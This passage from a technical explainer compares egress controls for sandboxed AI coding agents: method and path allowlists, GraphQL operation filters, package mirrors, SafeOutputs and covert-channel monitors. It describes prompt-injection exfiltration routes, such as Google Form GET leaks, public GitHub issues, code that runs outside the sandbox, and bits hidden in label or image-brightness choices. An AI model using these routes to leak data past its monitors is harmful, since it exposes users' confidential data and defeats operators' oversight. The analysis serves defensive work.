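    if the operation is not on the operation allowlist:
        reject
    if the request targets a repository outside the allowed set:
        reject
    forward the request
```

An operator may need both the operation allowlist and the node ID check. If an allowed repository is public, only the operation allowlist prevents the agent from posting data there. If the agent's job includes opening issues, the operator has to permit `createIssue`, and the node ID check then keeps the issues in the allowed repositories.

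### Rules for methods and paths

A simpler rule filters requests by HTTP method alone. In May 2026, OpenAI still offered a setting in Codex's cloud version that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. It blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the methods that normally send or change data. OpenAI's guide to the setting gives an example in which instructions in a GitHub issue make Codex send the latest commit message to an outside server by POST. The setting would block that upload even if the server were on the allowlist.

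It is less clear whether Codex can restrict methods on a user's own computer. Commands there have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. For users who turn the network on, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a "limited" mode that allows only the same three methods. But as of July 2026, the settings table in OpenAI's *Permissions* lists domain rules and no option for methods. The local proxy may therefore support a restriction that OpenAI's main reference doesn't tell users how to enable.

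A proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS request to enforce a method rule on it. According to the README for Codex's *network proxy*, limited mode blocks HTTPS connections that the proxy can't intercept. It also turns off SOCKS5, a more general way of connecting through a proxy, for the same reason. Developers who use Cloudflare's outbound Workers can write a method rule themselves, and Cloudflare's example refuses and logs every request except GETs.

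Path rules can be more selective. For example, an administrator of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can allow `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`. GitHub says the agent can then reach everything below that path, but not `/project-2` on the same host. An entry with only a domain is much broader and also covers every subdomain.

For api.anthropic.com, a path rule is more practical than a method rule. A sandbox that calls the model has to send POST requests, so the operator can't block POST. If the agent doesn't need to store files, the operator could allow the path for model calls but not the one for the Files API. This would have blocked the uploads that Rehberger and PromptArmor demonstrated, even without a check on the API key.

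| Leak | Only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Only approved paths | Only approved GraphQL operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File upload to an attacker's Anthropic account | Blocked | Blocked if the list omits the Files API | No effect |
| Public GitHub issue opened through GraphQL | Blocked, but so are GraphQL reads | Allowed if the agent can use GraphQL | Blocked if the list omits `createIssue` |
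| Data in the address of a Google Form | Allowed | Blocked if the list omits the form | No effect |

Codex's proxy also lets developers write rules called hooks. According to its README, these match only a request's method, path, query string and headers. Hooks could block the Files API or a particular form, but they couldn't distinguish a GraphQL request that opens an issue from one that lists pull requests.

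### How a GET request sends data

Limiting an agent to GET requests doesn't prevent leaks like those in PromptArmor's Google Forms attacks, because a GET request can submit a form with the stolen data in its URL.

By convention, a GET request only retrieves something, but its actual effect depends on the server. The proxy can enforce the method, but it can't determine whether the server will store what is in the address. HEAD and OPTIONS requests have addresses too, and a server may log every address it receives.

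This matters for Codex in the cloud because its "Common dependencies" preset includes google.com. OpenAI's guide doesn't say whether that entry covers subdomains, but other entries, such as githubusercontent.com, would be of little use without them. If google.com does cover docs.google.com, a user who chooses the preset and allows only the three read-only methods could still lose data through a Google Form.

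The method restriction is still worth using because one setting blocks file uploads, package publishing and GitHub's GraphQL mutations, and the operator doesn't have to study each service. But it can't guarantee that the agent only receives data.

### Read-only package mirrors

A read-only mirror lets an agent download software packages without access to a public registry. The operator runs the mirror, a server that stores copies of public packages or fetches them on request, and puts it on the allowlist instead of registry.npmjs.org. An attacker's npm token is useless there because the mirror doesn't support publishing.

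ChatGPT's code container works similarly. Willison (2026) reports that it blocks ordinary outbound requests from Python and other code but lets the package managers pip and npm fetch libraries through OpenAI's internal registry proxies. The container also has a separate download function for selected public addresses.

An agent can still leak data through a package mirror. If the mirror looks up any requested package name on the public registry, the agent can put a little information in the name, though the attacker would need some way to observe the lookup. A mirror with a fixed set of packages avoids this. An agent could also use the mirror's own network connection if it found a flaw in the mirror's software. GitLab makes this last point about every service on an allowlist.

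### Code that runs outside the sandbox

Even strict network rules apply only to code running inside the sandbox, but a coding agent writes code that will later run elsewhere.

Haulos encountered this problem with GitHub Actions. If an agent can push code that changes one of a repository's automated jobs, the code runs with unrestricted network access and the repository's secrets. Haulos prevented this by extending Airut's sandbox to GitHub Actions.

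OpenAI describes a similar risk on a user's own computer. An agent could add malicious code to a formatting tool installed locally in a folder that Git usually ignores. If the user's editor runs that tool whenever a file is saved, the code runs outside Codex's sandbox. The agent doesn't have to send any requests itself, so a proxy around the sandbox can't stop the leak.

### Writes by a separate component

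Another approach is to give the agent no write access. Agents in GitHub's Agentic Workflows can request changes, but a separate component called SafeOutputs determines which requests to carry out. GitHub describes the process for a new issue as follows.

1. The agent reads the repository through a read-only connection.
2. To open an issue, the agent calls a tool that records its request. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
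3. After the agent has exited, the software discards any requests that the workflow's author didn't permit. It checks the type and number of requests and looks for unwanted content, such as secrets or web addresses.
4. A separate job, which has permission to write issues, creates the ones that remain.

GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. GitHub puts the price at one extra job per workflow.

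Haulos takes this design as a sign that GitHub itself has concluded that agents shouldn't have GitHub tokens. The design would have prevented the leak in Airut, because the agent would have had no token for opening issues. The workflow's author also chooses which repositories can receive issues.

An issue in the right repository can still be public, and the default limits allow it to contain a lot of data. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that a workflow can create one issue per run even if its author configures no outputs. An issue can contain up to 65,000 characters of text and, by default, ten text attachments of up to 1 MB each. One permitted issue could therefore make thousands of pages public. The author can turn off attachments or issue creation entirely, but has to know that they are on.

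The content checks help catch recognisable secrets such as API keys, but they are less likely to catch the figures from a loan estimate, which look like ordinary text. GitHub also notes that some outputs can publish content or merge code automatically, so a person may not review them first. Some outputs have a staged mode that only produces a preview.

#### Checking the arguments of each request

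In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a similar separation for other tools. The agent sends each tool call to a gateway on another machine, which checks who the user is and whether the policy permits the call. The policy can restrict arguments such as file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data written.

Kodathala acknowledges that checking the user's identity doesn't stop an injection that acts with the user's authority. In that case, only the rules about arguments and the number of calls limit the damage. An attacker may also be able to combine several permitted calls into something harmful.

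One experiment tested two models on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each model ran 20 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. The models attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked them all, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. A 20-point drop from one blocked payment suggests that there were only about five such tasks.

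None of the attacks had succeeded without the gateway either, so in this test it had a drawback and prevented no thefts. The experiment is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows why operators may loosen such rules, since people often have good reasons to send something to a new recipient.

### Information hidden in permitted requests

Even a request that passes every check on its destination, operation and contents can carry hidden information. If an agent can choose among N acceptable messages, its choice can convey up to log₂ N bits to someone who knows what each message stands for. For example, an agent that gives an issue one of 16 labels can convey four bits, and a scanner finds no secret in the label because it looks normal.

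At four bits per issue, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 64 issues, and a 1 MB file about two million. Limiting the number of issues therefore gives real protection against this method. But free text offers far more choices than a label, so one long issue can hide much more than four bits.

The attacker also has to see the messages. Information hidden in a file that stays in the user's own Anthropic account doesn't reach an outsider. So the problem mainly concerns agents whose output is public or goes to people who aren't entitled to the data.

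In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tested a reference monitor, a component that every outgoing message must pass through and that the agent can't alter. The monitor rewrites messages to remove variations that could carry a code, so it doesn't depend on recognising a hidden message. It can also delay or block messages.

To test the monitor, he wrote fifteen encoders that hide random bits in text, images, audio or the way messages are sent. He also wrote decoders that try to recover the bits afterwards. He measured how much information survived with

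> I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where X is the hidden bit and Y is the bit that the decoder recovers. The result is 1 if every bit arrives intact and 0 if the decoder does no better than guessing.

By default, the monitor makes only changes that are unlikely to damage a legitimate message. With these settings, it removed an average of 60.2% of the hidden information in the text benchmark. It completely stopped five of the nine text encoders for which Metere lists a default result. The other four kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt. With everything switched on, it removed 100% of the hidden information.

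Leaks through images were harder to stop because an agent can encode information in each image's overall brightness, and making every image equally bright would ruin them. The monitor therefore rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this method to three bits per image (log₂ 8 = 3). An encoder that uses only one bit per image still works, but the other image and audio encoders failed. Metere points out that one bit can always leak because the agent can choose whether to send a message.

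The 100% figure applies only to the encoders that Metere wrote, and he wrote the monitor too. He acknowledges that some ways of hiding information are undetectable by design, which is why the monitor rewrites messages instead of only searching them. His strongest rewriting method has a language model rephrase the whole message, but he didn't include it in the measurements.

Full enforcement would also be hard to apply to a coding agent. The monitor standardises spacing and wording, but spacing can change what a Python program does, and a rephrased program may not run. Rewriting preserves a message's meaning, so it wouldn't stop an agent from openly writing the loan figures in an issue. A separate part of the monitor scans for credentials and for data that the operator has marked as sensitive.

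### The cost of detailed rules

Haulos began with two general mechanisms, path rules and credential masking, but they weren't enough for GitHub. The allowlist of GraphQL operations is general too, but checking which repository a request targets required code specific to GitHub. Other services would need their own code, which someone would have to update when the APIs changed. An allowlist at least blocks new operations until the operator approves them, whereas a blocklist would let them through.

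Haulos also warns that each addition gives the proxy more code in which an attacker might find a bug. Protective software can also fail unnoticed. GitLab's agent sandbox needs certain system privileges. If they are missing, the agent by default runs without the sandbox and only logs a warning. GitLab has since added a setting that stops the job instead.

Given these costs, Haulos expects most organisations to ignore many of the remaining risks and rely on attacks being unlikely to succeed. He thinks this may be reasonable in some cases, since posting data in public GitHub issues is probably not their largest security gap. He has not yet seen a product that seriously attempts a comprehensive network sandbox with detailed rules. He sees an opportunity to build one, but thinks it equally possible that companies will sell firewalls that use language models and other heuristics to guess which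 requests are malicious.

How acceptable the risk is depends on what the agent can read and who can see its output. An agent that works only on public code has little to leak beyond its credentials. If an agent reads confidential files but never needs to publish anything, removing its write access to public repositories causes little disruption and doesn't require a complicated proxy.
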